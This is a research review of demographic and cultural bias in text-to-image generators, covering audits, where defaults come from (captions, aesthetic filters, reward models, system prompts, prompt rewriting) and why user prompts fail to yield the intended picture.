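The models can draw other versions of success. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues showed this in a steering experiment with the three downloadable models and the 20 values that had the narrowest range of pictures. They gave a language model the common scenes for each value and a list of the kinds of setting, company, activity and social position a scene could have. The language model wrote 20 alternatives, such as people of different ages celebrating at home.

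They tried two ways of using these scenes. The first was simply to add the scene to the end of the prompt. The second left the prompt alone and changed its embedding:

steered = prompt + λ × M × (scene − empty)

All the terms except λ and M are embeddings, and "empty" is the embedding of a blank prompt. M limits the change to the unused positions after the prompt's last word, and λ sets the strength of the change. The program used the steered embedding only in the early rounds of generation, when the picture's layout forms, and then returned fully or partly to the original embedding.

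For FLUX.2, breadth rose from 3.30 scenes to 18.7 with added text and 21.5 with a changed embedding. The same two methods raised it from 3.48 to 25.0 and 22.1 for Qwen-Image, and from 7.64 to 17.3 and 22.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. An automatic score for visual appeal barely changed for FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image but fell from 5.41 to just over 4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The gains are less impressive than they look, because the design supplies most of the variety. Of the 50 pictures in each steered set, 40 came from the 20 new scenes, two pictures per scene, and only 10 from the plain prompt. If a model merely followed its instructions, so that each new scene formed its own group and the 10 plain pictures were all alike, the breadth would be

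1 / (20 × 0.04² + 0.2²) = 13.9

On the other hand, the reported increase is probably too small, because the "before" figures seem to be averages over all the positive values, and the 20 narrowest values must have started lower. Either way, the experiment shows that the models can depart from their defaults when someone describes an alternative. They didn't always do so completely. When the researchers steered "a successful person" toward time with family or friends, Stable Diffusion 3.5 often kept the business clothes.

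### Do the models share any values?

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found much more agreement between models than Balestri's results on gender might suggest. The study tested six systems, including FLUX.2 and Nano Banana 2 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image), on 960 social situations that can play out in more than one way. For a prompt about a family setting the rules for their home, all six systems showed everyone drawing up the rules together rather than the parents announcing them.

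The situations cover six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as individualism against collectivism. A panel of vision-language models decided which side of the dimension each picture supported, if any. The score for a dimension is

S = (A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

where each term is a number of pictures. If 60 pictures support only individualism, 30 only collectivism and 10 both, S is 0.3. Pictures that support neither side drop out.

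All six systems leaned toward equality over hierarchy, individualism, care over competition, long-term thinking and enjoyment over restraint. Lyu and colleagues tried two methods, which gave different results for the sixth dimension, uncertainty avoidance (roughly, how much people dislike unpredictable situations). One method looked only for evidence that the panel had predicted from the prompt, and the other searched each picture afresh. They prefer the second, which agreed with human reviewers on 84% of decisions in a check of only 60 pictures.

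Translating the prompts from English into Chinese changed no score by more than 0.09 on average, so a Chinese user who writes in Chinese gets much the same social world as an American. Naming China instead of the United States in English prompts had a larger effect. It raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 and lowered the individualism score by 0.22, but most systems still leaned the same way. In the national surveys that Lyu and colleagues cite, China scores 80 out of 100 for acceptance of hierarchy and the United States scores 40. For indulgence, China scores 24 and the United States 68. The systems lean toward the American side on both dimensions, although pictures of cheerful, egalitarian families could owe as much to the conventions of advertising as to any one country.

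Together with Balestri's audit, this suggests that current models share part of a worldview. They seem to depict similar relationships among families and colleagues, and both products in Balestri's audit depicted a person as a white young adult. But they can differ completely in whether that person is a man or a woman.

### What happens when the picture tells a story?

In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used 140 prompts in English and Korean that describe two people without specifying which of them did something. One prompt describes a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom fails to help. The researchers requested each scene as a single photograph, which can leave open who acted, and as a storyboard and a four-panel comic, which have to show it. The commercial models they tested were GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2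 and Nano Banana Pro. They labelled each picture themselves as biased (it follows the stereotype), counter-biased (it reverses the stereotype) or neutral.

On average, 25.9% of the commercial models' photographs were biased. The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Park, Min and colleagues conclude that narrative formats amplify stereotypes.

Their own figures allow a different reading. For GPT-Image-2 with English prompts, the biased share rose from 17.7% of photographs to 40.3% of comics, but the counter-biased share rose even faster, from 14.5% to 43.3%, as the neutral share fell from 67.7% to 16.4%. Lyu and colleagues' formula, which ignores neutral pictures, would give about +0.10 for the photographs, a slight lean towards the stereotype, and −0.04 for the comics, a slight lean against it. There were fewer than 70 pictures of each kind,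 so both numbers are compatible with no lean. The model clearly picked one of the two people more often in comics than in photographs. The Korean comics lean more clearly towards the stereotype, with 48.5% biased and 36.8% counter-biased.

The researchers also noticed that the stories portrayed the two people's failures differently, which the labels miss. The truck driver seemed confused or incompetent when he failed to help, while the optometrist had a respectable excuse, such as a heavy workload. A model can therefore show both people failing equally often and still treat them unequally. A neutral label is not always a good sign either. Two older downloadable models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, were neutral 93.6% of the time, largely because they followed the prompts too poorly to show who had done what.

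### How much depends on the judge and the baseline?

Most recent audits use one AI model to judge another's pictures, and the choice of judge can change the results a great deal. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Qwen-Image drew a known stereotype when the prompt left the relevant attribute open. One judge found the stereotype in 52.5% of the pictures and another in 37.0%, mostly because the second answered "neither" more often. Both found the opposite of the stereotype in only about 5% of the pictures or fewer, so they agree that the pictures lean toward the stereotype but not on how often they show it. Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 scenes because the model's pictures of them leaned toward the stereotype, so neither percentage applies to prompts in general.

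The same image counts can show a large disparity or very little, depending on the baseline. Ferreira describes an earlier audit in which DALL-E Mini, a small model from 2021, drew roughly equal numbers of white and non-white pastors. The auditors counted this as a large disparity because most pastors in the United States are white. They would have found little disparity if their baseline had been equal shares.

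Basu, Singh and colleagues report that 88% of the British houses that Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated were brick. This lowers their diversity score, which is highest when every building material appears equally often, but a great many British houses really are brick. The same model made 99% of Egyptian houses stone, which is harder to justify by Egypt's actual housing. For wealth, the researchers chose as their ideal a full range of conditions rather than uniform prosperity, so a model that showed only prosperous-looking Nigerian houses would also fall short.

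Ferreira doubts that a correct baseline always exists. A technology conference in Silicon Valley has a different mix of people from one in Nairobi, and the prompt "a technology conference" doesn't specify either. Which mix a picture should show is therefore partly a moral question that can't be settled by counting people. But auditors can compare two prompts, two countries or two products without deciding what the right mix would be. For example, 99.2% and 13.5% can't both be close to the correct share of men among "human beings", whatever that share is.

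## Where do the defaults come from?

Several groups influence an image model's defaults, mostly without knowing it. Web authors write the captions, dataset builders decide which pictures to keep, raters judge which pictures look best, and product teams add software that interprets or rewrites the prompt. Researchers have mostly studied these influences one at a time, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

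### Captions from the web

*Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) estimates which countries the captions in three large public image collections refer to. Of the captions that indicated a location, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American countries.

Language explains part of this. One of the three collections contains only English captions. In a multilingual collection, the researchers found that captions in Spanish, Greek, Hindi and Japanese were mostly linked to places where people speak those languages. Keeping only English captions therefore also determines much of a collection's geography, perhaps unintentionally.

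Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label about 200 million people in a smaller relative of LAION-5B. The software labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It labelled about 28% as white, roughly four times the share labelled as Black, the next largest group, and found no clear sign of race in more than half. White people were therefore a majority of those with a racial label, but far below the 96% that Balestri found in two commercial products. Those products may have learned from very different pictures, but the gap still suggests that counting the people in a dataset may not be enough to predict a model's default.

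The words that appear with each group of people matter more. Men appeared in pictures captioned with crime-related words 57% more often than their overall share would predict. People whom the software labelled Middle Eastern appeared 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate.

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such pairings carry over into generated pictures, using a few thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the training pictures whose captions used it, leaving out pictures that showed both men and women. They generated 100 pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion and calculated the same share. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, so a straight line relating them accounts for about 64% of the variation between words.

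This is good evidence that models learn their gender defaults largely from the pairings in the data. The remaining third or so may also come from the data, but less directly. For instance, a word that rarely appears with women might often appear beside a word that does appear with them. Some may also come from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions that OpenAI hasn't published. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white.

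### Whose taste filters the pictures?

Dataset builders use software to select good pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits one influential program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which rates the beauty of pictures from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with it.

About 1.2 billion pictures with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 of them scored at least 6.5. Captions that mention women are over-represented in the higher-scoring group, while captions that mention men or LGBTQ people are under-represented.

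Taylor and colleagues also ran the program on 249,351 pictures of works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None were African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian works. The researchers call this an "imperial gaze", meaning that the program rates art by white, Western tastes.

Their own figures suggest that the type of object matters at least as much as the culture. No Greek or Roman work reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 pieces of European sculpture and decorative art did. That European department's median score was 4.72, compared with 4.71 for the department covering Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The program seems to score flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects. This still puts a culture at a disadvantage if the museum represents it mostly through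 objects.

The ratings behind the program came from few kinds of people. About 60% of the rated pictures came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members had rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, with the 50 most active supplying 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the program on his own and weighted the three sets according to what he called his "subjective taste".

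The audit shows which pictures score highly and whose ratings shaped the scores. The filter's effect on a finished model's defaults is less certain, because Taylor and colleagues didn't train one model with the filter and another without it.

### Does training exaggerate the data?

A model can also turn out more lopsided than the pictures it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it in Stable Diffusion for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures of each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation, using the formula

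amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10% of the generated ones are, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points. Seshadri and colleagues argue that most of this comes from differences between the training captions and the prompts, rather than from training exaggerating the data. Captions often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected, while the prompts do not. Among the training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

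Suppose that 20 of 100 pictured mechanics are women (an invented figure). At those rates, about 6 women and 56 men have captions that don't mention gender, so women make up about 10% of that group. The prompt "a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so a model that had learned the captions perfectly would show women about 10% of the time, even though 20% of the mechanics in its training images were women.

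The researchers repeated the comparison with captions increasingly like the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

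The last figure is low partly because many of those captions stated the person's gender, and the model nearly always followed that. For captions that didn't mention gender, the average was 2.05 points.

The original 12.57-point difference accurately describes what users get, since the generated mechanics are more often men than the mechanics in the training pictures. As a claim about the learning process, though, most of it is probably an artefact of the comparison. The difference arises because web authors write "female mechanic" in captions for a woman but just "mechanic" for a man, so the model learns that "mechanic" on its own usually goes with a man.

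Some amplification remains unexplained. Even compared with similar captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" but only 1.11 for "A photo of the face of". The averages could also hide the effect of classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes one prompt from others. If it pushed some captions further towards men and others further towards women, these shifts would partly cancel out. The study covers two old versions of one model, so newer models may behave differently.

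### Tuning towards pictures that people like

After the main training, developers often adjust a model to produce pictures that people prefer. They collect human judgments of generated pictures and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They can then use the reward model's scores to fine-tune the image model or to choose among its pictures.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested whether people judge the picture or the person in it. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and later to rate how attractive each face was. They told the participants that AI had made all the faces, but half were real photographs. Even among the real photographs, which should differ little in image quality, people tended to rank the more attractive faces higher. The tendency was stronger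 when participants ranked by aesthetic preference, but it also appeared when they ranked by "image fidelity/quality".

Reward models pick up the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues used software to edit 100 faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. In four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, the score correlated more with attractiveness than with any other attribute (0.49 to 0.68). Using reward models to guide generation made faces younger and more feminine, and could override a request for an unattractive face.

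Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, show how far a reward model can move a picture. They started with pictures of people from particular groups and paired them with prompts that didn't mention any group. They then adjusted the starting noise, step by step, to raise

R(g(e, ε), u)

where g(e, ε) is the picture, u the prompt and R the reward model's score. If R measured only quality, the person should have stayed roughly the same. But with two widely used reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the pictures of Black people turned into pictures that a classifier labelled white. A third, PickScore, increased the share of pictures that a filter flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

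This experiment pushed individual pictures hard towards a high score without changing the image model. It is therefore strong evidence about what the reward models score highly, but only weak evidence about how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a product's defaults. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) comes closer to tracing bias all the way from human ratings through reward models to finished generators, but it studies video generators.

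Reward models can also push gender in opposite directions. Mannering and colleagues found that guided generation made faces more feminine, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of women into men. Different tuning might therefore help explain why Balestri found mostly women in Gemini's pictures and mostly men in GPT's, but outsiders can't check this without knowing how the companies tuned their products.

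### When a language model reads the prompt

The influences described so far would all exist even if the software took the prompt exactly as written. Park and colleagues examined what happens when a large language model interprets the prompt. They compared four image models that use the older kind of text encoder (two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1) with four that use a language model (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2).

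Their benchmark has 1,024 prompts, made from 256 occupations at four levels of detail. The first level gives only the occupation ("A botanist"). The second adds one attribute ("An Asian botanist"), and the third adds an activity, such as listening to music. For the fourth, a language model expanded the original prompt into a long description. Each image model generates ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 10,240.

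A vision-language model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the images. The bias score is 0 if every category is equally common and 1 if everyone falls into the same one. The score leaves out any attribute that the prompt specifies, so images for the prompt "a male botanist" don't count as biased for showing men.

The models that use a language model were more skewed at all four levels and followed the prompts more closely. When a second program did the labelling, the older-style models scored between 0.81 and 0.84, while SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image scored 0.86 and 0.87.

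That gap is small and depends on the scoring method. When GPT-4o did the labelling, one of the older-style models scored 0.886, above SANA1.5's 0.859. The age categories also include babies and children, so a model gets a worse score if it never shows a botanist as a baby or child. When Park and colleagues used young, middle-aged and older adults instead, SANA1.5 scored 0.685, within the older-style models' range of 0.667 to 0.699. The models also differ in size, training data and tuning, so the comparison can't show that the language model caused the extra skew.

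Skew also increased when a prompt named one attribute, as with "A female civil engineer" and blonde hair. The second labelling program's results suggest this mostly affected ethnicity. Between the first and second levels, the ethnicity score rose from 0.773 to 0.881 for SANA1.5 and from 0.725 to 0.828 for Qwen-Image, while the age scores fell slightly. A user who corrects one default may therefore strengthen another.

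### What happens without the system prompt?

Park and colleagues suspected the system prompt of adding to the skew. They encoded each occupation with and without it and measured how far the embedding leaned towards one gender:

lean = cos(male, e) − cos(female, e)

Here e is the embedding of the occupation, and "male" and "female" are average embeddings of words such as "he" and "she". A lean of zero means the occupation is equally close to both. Removing the system prompt brought the lean closer to zero, and the language model used far fewer gendered words when the researchers had it write out its interpretation.

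The pictures themselves barely changed. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5, although SANA1.5's gender score rose slightly. The test shows that system prompts affect how the language model represents an occupation, but suggests that they cause only a small part of the skew in the pictures.

The instructions look harmless. Qwen-Image's system prompt asks for details such as colour, shape, size and texture, and doesn't mention people. SANA1.5's mentions them only in an example about a city street with "a diverse crowd". But asking for more detail seems to be enough to bring out associations the language model already has. When Park and colleagues asked a language model to expand "a credit analyst", for instance, it described a woman in her late twenties.

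### FairPro

FairPro, the remedy Park and colleagues propose, writes a new system prompt for every request. It first has the language model identify stereotypes or cultural assumptions that might arise from the user's prompt and, in the same step, write an instruction to counter them. The text encoder then encodes the original prompt under this instruction, and the image generator works as usual. If the user asks for "a female data engineer", the instruction should keep her female but vary her age, ethnicity and appearance.

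The researchers compared several alternatives on the prompts that gave only an occupation:

| Version | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| The same fairness instruction every time | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

A fixed fairness instruction in the system prompt made both models slightly more skewed. FairPro did better and needed no retraining. It slowed generation by about 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA1.5. Qwen-Image followed prompts as well as before, while SANA1.5 followed them a little less closely.

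Even so, the scores remain much nearer to 1 than to 0. Across all four levels of detail, FairPro lowered the average from 0.902 to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 for SANA1.5. It helped most with gender and hardly at all with age. If the language layer caused most of the skew, we might expect a targeted correction there to lower the scores further. The result fits better with the view that much of the skew comes from the image generator and its training data, although a better instruction might reduce it more.

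The bias score also favors FairPro's approach, since FairPro's instructions call for "globally inclusive" descriptions and the score is best when every group appears equally often. A user who wants botanists typical of her own country could find the new pictures no closer to what she had in mind.

### Hidden rewriting

Prompt revision goes further, because it changes the words the image generator receives. Urman and colleagues built the WORLDVIEW benchmark to study it. The benchmark covers 14 subjects, such as housing, politics and holidays, with 20 everyday prompts for each. Every prompt has one version that names no country and 31 that combine a place with a language, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. The combinations use 15 languages, and the benchmark has 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts in total.

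In published examples of prompt rewriting, DALL-E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into a politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala nearby. An Egyptian doing sports became a person running along the Nile past the pyramids. GPT Image put a Finnish lawyer in a snowy street with a hint of the national flag.

The models also added assumptions to prompts that didn't name a country. Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into five people of five different ethnicities having a picnic, presumably because of a diversity instruction from OpenAI.

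The United States had the lowest markedness score, from 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system. The United Kingdom came next (0.24 to 0.35), followed by Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest score, up to 0.47 for DALL-E 3, followed closely by places in the Middle East and North Africa.

Markedness doesn't show whether the rewriting uses the same few details for a country in every prompt. To measure that, Urman and colleagues devised a flattening score. They listed the words that the rewriting had added, without place names, and looked for words that were common for one country but rare for the others. They then calculated

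flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of a country's added vocabulary that is distinctive to it. Spread is the share of its prompts that gained at least one of its ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the vocabulary is distinctive and 85% of the prompts gained at least one of the top ten words, the score is 0.525.

Those are roughly the figures for Switzerland, where words such as "alps", "chalet" and "snow" turned up in prompts on nearly every subject. All three Swiss versions (German, French and Italian) scored above 0.48 in every system. The highest single score, 0.55, was for Finland with prompts in Swedish. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

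The researchers also read through the most distinctive words and found familiar stereotypes:

- **Egypt:** pyramids, sphinxes and pharaohs
- **Mexico:** sombreros, mariachi bands and cactuses
- **Saudi Arabia:** deserts, palms and robes

Switzerland and Finland, both rich European countries, were the most flattened, and Romania was among the least. Urman and colleagues emphasise the treatment of non-Western countries, but a division between the West and everyone else fits the markedness scores only roughly and the flattening scores even less well. A country's tourist image may matter more, though the study didn't test that.

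The safety filters also blocked prompts about some countries more often than others. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and 50% of those about Russia, even after repeated attempts, but fewer than 17% of those about the English-speaking countries. GPT Image refused less often and more evenly across countries, and Imagen 4 refused none of the prompts.

### Does the rewriting change the pictures?

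A stereotyped text followed by a stereotyped picture doesn't prove that the text was responsible, because the image generator might have drawn the same thing anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with two downloadable models that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev:

1. They took the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with the versions that GPT Image's rewriting step had produced.
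2. They gave both versions of each prompt to both models and kept every other setting the same.
3. A vision-language model described each picture in words.
4. They compared the descriptions for markedness, flattening and distinctive words.

Since only the prompt changed, any systematic difference must come from the rewriting. For FLUX.2, the rewritten prompts raised markedness for all four countries; the median for the United Kingdom, for example, rose from 0.588 to 0.698. For SDXL, they clearly raised it for three countries, but the change for India was too small to distinguish from chance. Flattening rose in every case.

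With FLUX.2, the share of British pictures whose descriptions contained the word "Jack", mostly from "Union Jack", rose from 12% to 40%. The share of Australian pictures with deserts rose from 0% to 14%, and the share of British pictures with rain rose from 0% to 9%.

The images of India show that image generators have stereotypes of their own. FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and rewriting the prompts added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. In the three commercial systems, an average of 33% to 46% of the distinctive words in the picture descriptions were already distinctive in the rewritten prompts. The rest may have come from the image generator, though some could reflect how the vision-language model describes pictures.

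A smaller follow-up on Switzerland compared prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts that added "in Switzerland" and with rewritten versions of those English prompts. Rewriting introduced things like fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen are more Bavarian and Austrian than Swiss. Changing the language and rewriting together had a slightly larger effect than rewriting alone, so the language doesn't explain the whole difference.

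This is the most direct causal evidence for any of the influences, but it covers a narrow case. Apart from Switzerland, the experiment includes only English-speaking countries, and none of those is among the most flattened. The researchers had to choose a language model to rewrite the prompts for GPT Image. They used a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, and ChatGPT may use another. They also made the test pictures with image generators other than the one in the product. Rewritten prompts are also more detailed, so a useful further control would be to add as much detail without national symbols.

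The wider audit also has gaps. It covers two companies and only one country in sub-Saharan Africa, Cameroon. The researchers checked the automatic descriptions by eye for just 150 pictures, and they don't say what a fair picture of Finland or Egypt would contain.

### Whose choices are these?

The source depends on the default. If the prompt "a mechanic" produces a man, the most likely explanation is the habits of the people who wrote the web captions. If he is young and handsome, the raters may have had more influence. If he has a Union Jack behind him because the prompt mentioned Britain, the prompt-rewriting step is a likely cause.

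But hardly any of these people chose the resulting defaults. The web authors were describing pictures for their own sites, and the raters were picking the better picture. Qwen-Image's developers asked for colours and textures. Probably nobody decided to put a koala beside the Australian politician either. OpenAI decided to have a language model rewrite prompts, and that model had learned about Australia from other people's writing.

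These groups also differ greatly in how much they can change the defaults. A web author who rewrites one caption has almost no effect on a model trained on billions of them, and a rater has little more. Dataset builders can change the mix of pictures, but only for models that haven't been trained yet. A product team can edit a system prompt or a rewriting step without retraining the model, although the failure of the fixed fairness instruction shows that the edit may not work. The company behind the product also chooses the data, filters and reward models. So the output mostly reflects the habits of web authors and raters, but company decisions shape what reaches users.

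For most commercial products, outsiders can't tell how much each group contributed, and checking has become harder for at least one product. Urman and colleagues planned to include xAI's image generator, but the company stopped showing developers the rewritten prompts around March 2026, before the researchers could collect their data.

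## Why does a prompt often fail to produce the image its author meant?

Users can change the prompt, but not the captions, ratings and standing instructions behind a model's defaults. If the model shows a young teacher, asking for an old one often works. When the image is still wrong, there are five possible causes: the user hasn't decided what she wants, she knows what she wants but doesn't say it, words can't express it, the model overrides what she said, or the model never learned the thing she asked for.

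### Norman's gulfs

The usual terms for such failures come from Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist who wrote in 1988 about the design of everyday objects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his two "gulfs". The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a system do what one wants, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what it did.

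Norman also divided every interaction into stages, from forming a goal and an intention to comparing the result with the goal. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, argue that designers have mostly taken the intention for granted. Someone who clicks the "Bold" button in a word processor already knows that she wants bold type. With a chatbot, she can type anything instead of choosing a button, which narrows the gulf of execution, but she has to work out the details of her intention and predict how the program will interpret them.

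Subramonyam and colleagues call this new difficulty the gulf of envisioning. It consists of not knowing exactly what the task should be, how to put it into words, and what to expect in return. They wrote about language models, but most of their argument also applies to images. One difference is that a user can take in an image at a glance, so trying again takes less time than it would with a long text.

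The gulf of envisioning concerns what the user knows, and two of the five causes lie in the model instead:

| Cause | Where it arises | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The user hasn't settled what she wants | Envisioning | Seeing alternatives and deciding |
| She doesn't say it | Envisioning | A fuller prompt |
| Words can't carry it | Execution | Other words, or a reference picture |
| The model overrides it | The model | More attempts, or a stronger control than a prompt |
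| The model never learned it | The model | New training pictures |

The gulf of evaluation makes all five harder to deal with, because the user sees only a wrong picture and has to guess the cause.

### The user hasn't settled what she wants

A user might ask for a picture of a school without having thought about whether the pupils wear uniforms. No picture can match or miss her intention on that point, because she doesn't have one yet.

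Subramonyam and colleagues expect that people often write prompts before deciding what they want. Writing a speech yourself takes planning, which forces you to decide what it should contain. Someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" skips that step and has no standard of her own for judging the finished draft. They also expect her to fixate on the first result and make small changes to it, when something quite different might have suited her better. Their argument rests on older research about problem-solving, including a study in which artists drew still lifes. Those who first rearranged the objects and tried other viewpoints made drawings that experts rated as more original. None of that research involved image generators, so it makes the prediction plausible but doesn't test it.

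For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Barve, Mao and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, asking them to describe or sketch what they expected to see for queries such as "a photo of a French person". They then showed them pictures from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core, and revealed only at the end that AI had made them. Participants talked readily about clothes, poses and backgrounds, but rarely mentioned gender or ethnicity before seeing the pictures. Some may have found these too obvious to mention, and others may have had no preference.

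At least one participant changed his mind during the interview. He thought the first pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly light-skinned women with Western features, matched his idea of beauty, but he preferred a more varied set once he saw it. If he had been using the product himself, he would probably have stopped at the first set and never discovered this preference.

### She wants it but doesn't say it

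The same participants imagined many details that the queries left out. One expected the French person to stand in a narrow street with balconies, flowers and a small café, and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Another pictured a scientist in a large white coat and huge glasses, holding a laptop or notebook and concentrating on an experiment. Barve and colleagues wrote the queries, so the study doesn't show how much of this detail people would have typed themselves, though few would have typed all of it.

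Leaving details out of a prompt is often reasonable. A longer prompt takes effort, and Subramonyam and colleagues point out that a merely adequate result may not justify that effort. People are also used to listeners who share their background and fill in the rest, such as a colleague at the same school who would know about the uniforms.

When a prompt fails only because it leaves out details, adding them solves the problem. *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Groote and Riccio, 2026) is a study of ten artists using Stable Diffusion 3. One of them, an Italian filmmaker, knew from experience that such models tend to make southern Italy look like Tuscany, which is in central Italy. His short prompt about a boy in a southern town produced a Tuscan-looking landscape. He got the landscape he wanted with a longer prompt that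 included wind farms, few houses, distant mountains and humid heat.

Implying a detail in a prompt is less reliable than stating it. An Argentinian artist in the same study kept getting shirtless men when he asked for "a gay man". He added that the man was walking down the street, assuming this implied clothes, but the man was still shirtless.

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scene in a prompt changes the way a person is depicted. The study used FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations. Some prompts gave only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and some added an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. About 99% of the flight attendants pictured were women, and about a third of the pictures of bakers included aprons. Both shares varied little with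 the scene.

Kolli and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate persistence, so they aren't typical of every attribute. An unrelated scene slightly reduced the average concentration within an occupation, from 0.724 without a scene to 0.694, on a scale where 1 means that every picture has the same label. A user who wants a baker without an apron probably can't rely on placing the baker on a park bench to remove it.

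### Words can't carry it

Sometimes a prompt accurately describes the image the user wants, but the model associates its words with something else. A Singaporean artist in de Groote and Riccio's study asked for a realistic Japanese girl in a kimono and got an anime character. When she replaced "kimono" with "Japanese traditional ethnic costume", the next picture looked like a photograph. "Kimono" is the more precise term in ordinary English, but this model apparently also associated it with a drawing style.

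Negation causes similar trouble. An artist from the games industry asked for a woman who was an expert in AI research and added "No glasses", "No white person" and "No pretty face", but all three features stayed. One likely reason is that training captions mostly describe what a picture contains. The word "glasses" therefore appears mainly beside pictures of glasses, and the model has few examples from which to learn how "no" changes the meaning.

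Other intentions are hard to put into words, or into few enough words. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua wanted pictures of stylish elderly Africans on a fashion runway, according to Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white kids* (2023). He gave Midjourney prompts such as "elegant African man on the runway" and got people in tattered clothes who looked poor. He got what he wanted after supplying about 40 pictures, some of them edited, including photographs of his parents and of fashion shows. The pictures may have conveyed a kind of elegance that the word "elegant" didn't. Or Midjourney may have linked "African" so closely to poverty that the association overrode "elegant", and the pictures were a stronger instruction.

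A prompt can also fail because a picture can't clearly show what its author meant. One artist wanted to show a person with mental health problems and always got somebody sad and alone. Many people with such problems look like anyone else, so an accurate picture might be indistinguishable from one of a person without them. Dai and colleagues met the same problem when they compared requests to Qwen-Image for a stereotype with requests for its opposite. For attributes such as disability, nationality and sexual orientation, the model fulfilled both requests at most 12% of the time. Some of these failures reflect the limits of pictures more than what the model has learned.

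### The model overrides what she said

In the clearest failures, the prompt states an attribute and the picture contradicts it. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to correct stereotypes in an early version of Stable Diffusion by stating the attributes they wanted. The prompt "a poor person" had produced faces with dark skin, so they asked for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had dark skin, though some now had blue eyes. They also asked for an African man with his "fancy house", and then with his "mansion", and got a simple hut or a broken building. When they described the man as wealthy instead, the images showed him in a suit but with the same kind of house.

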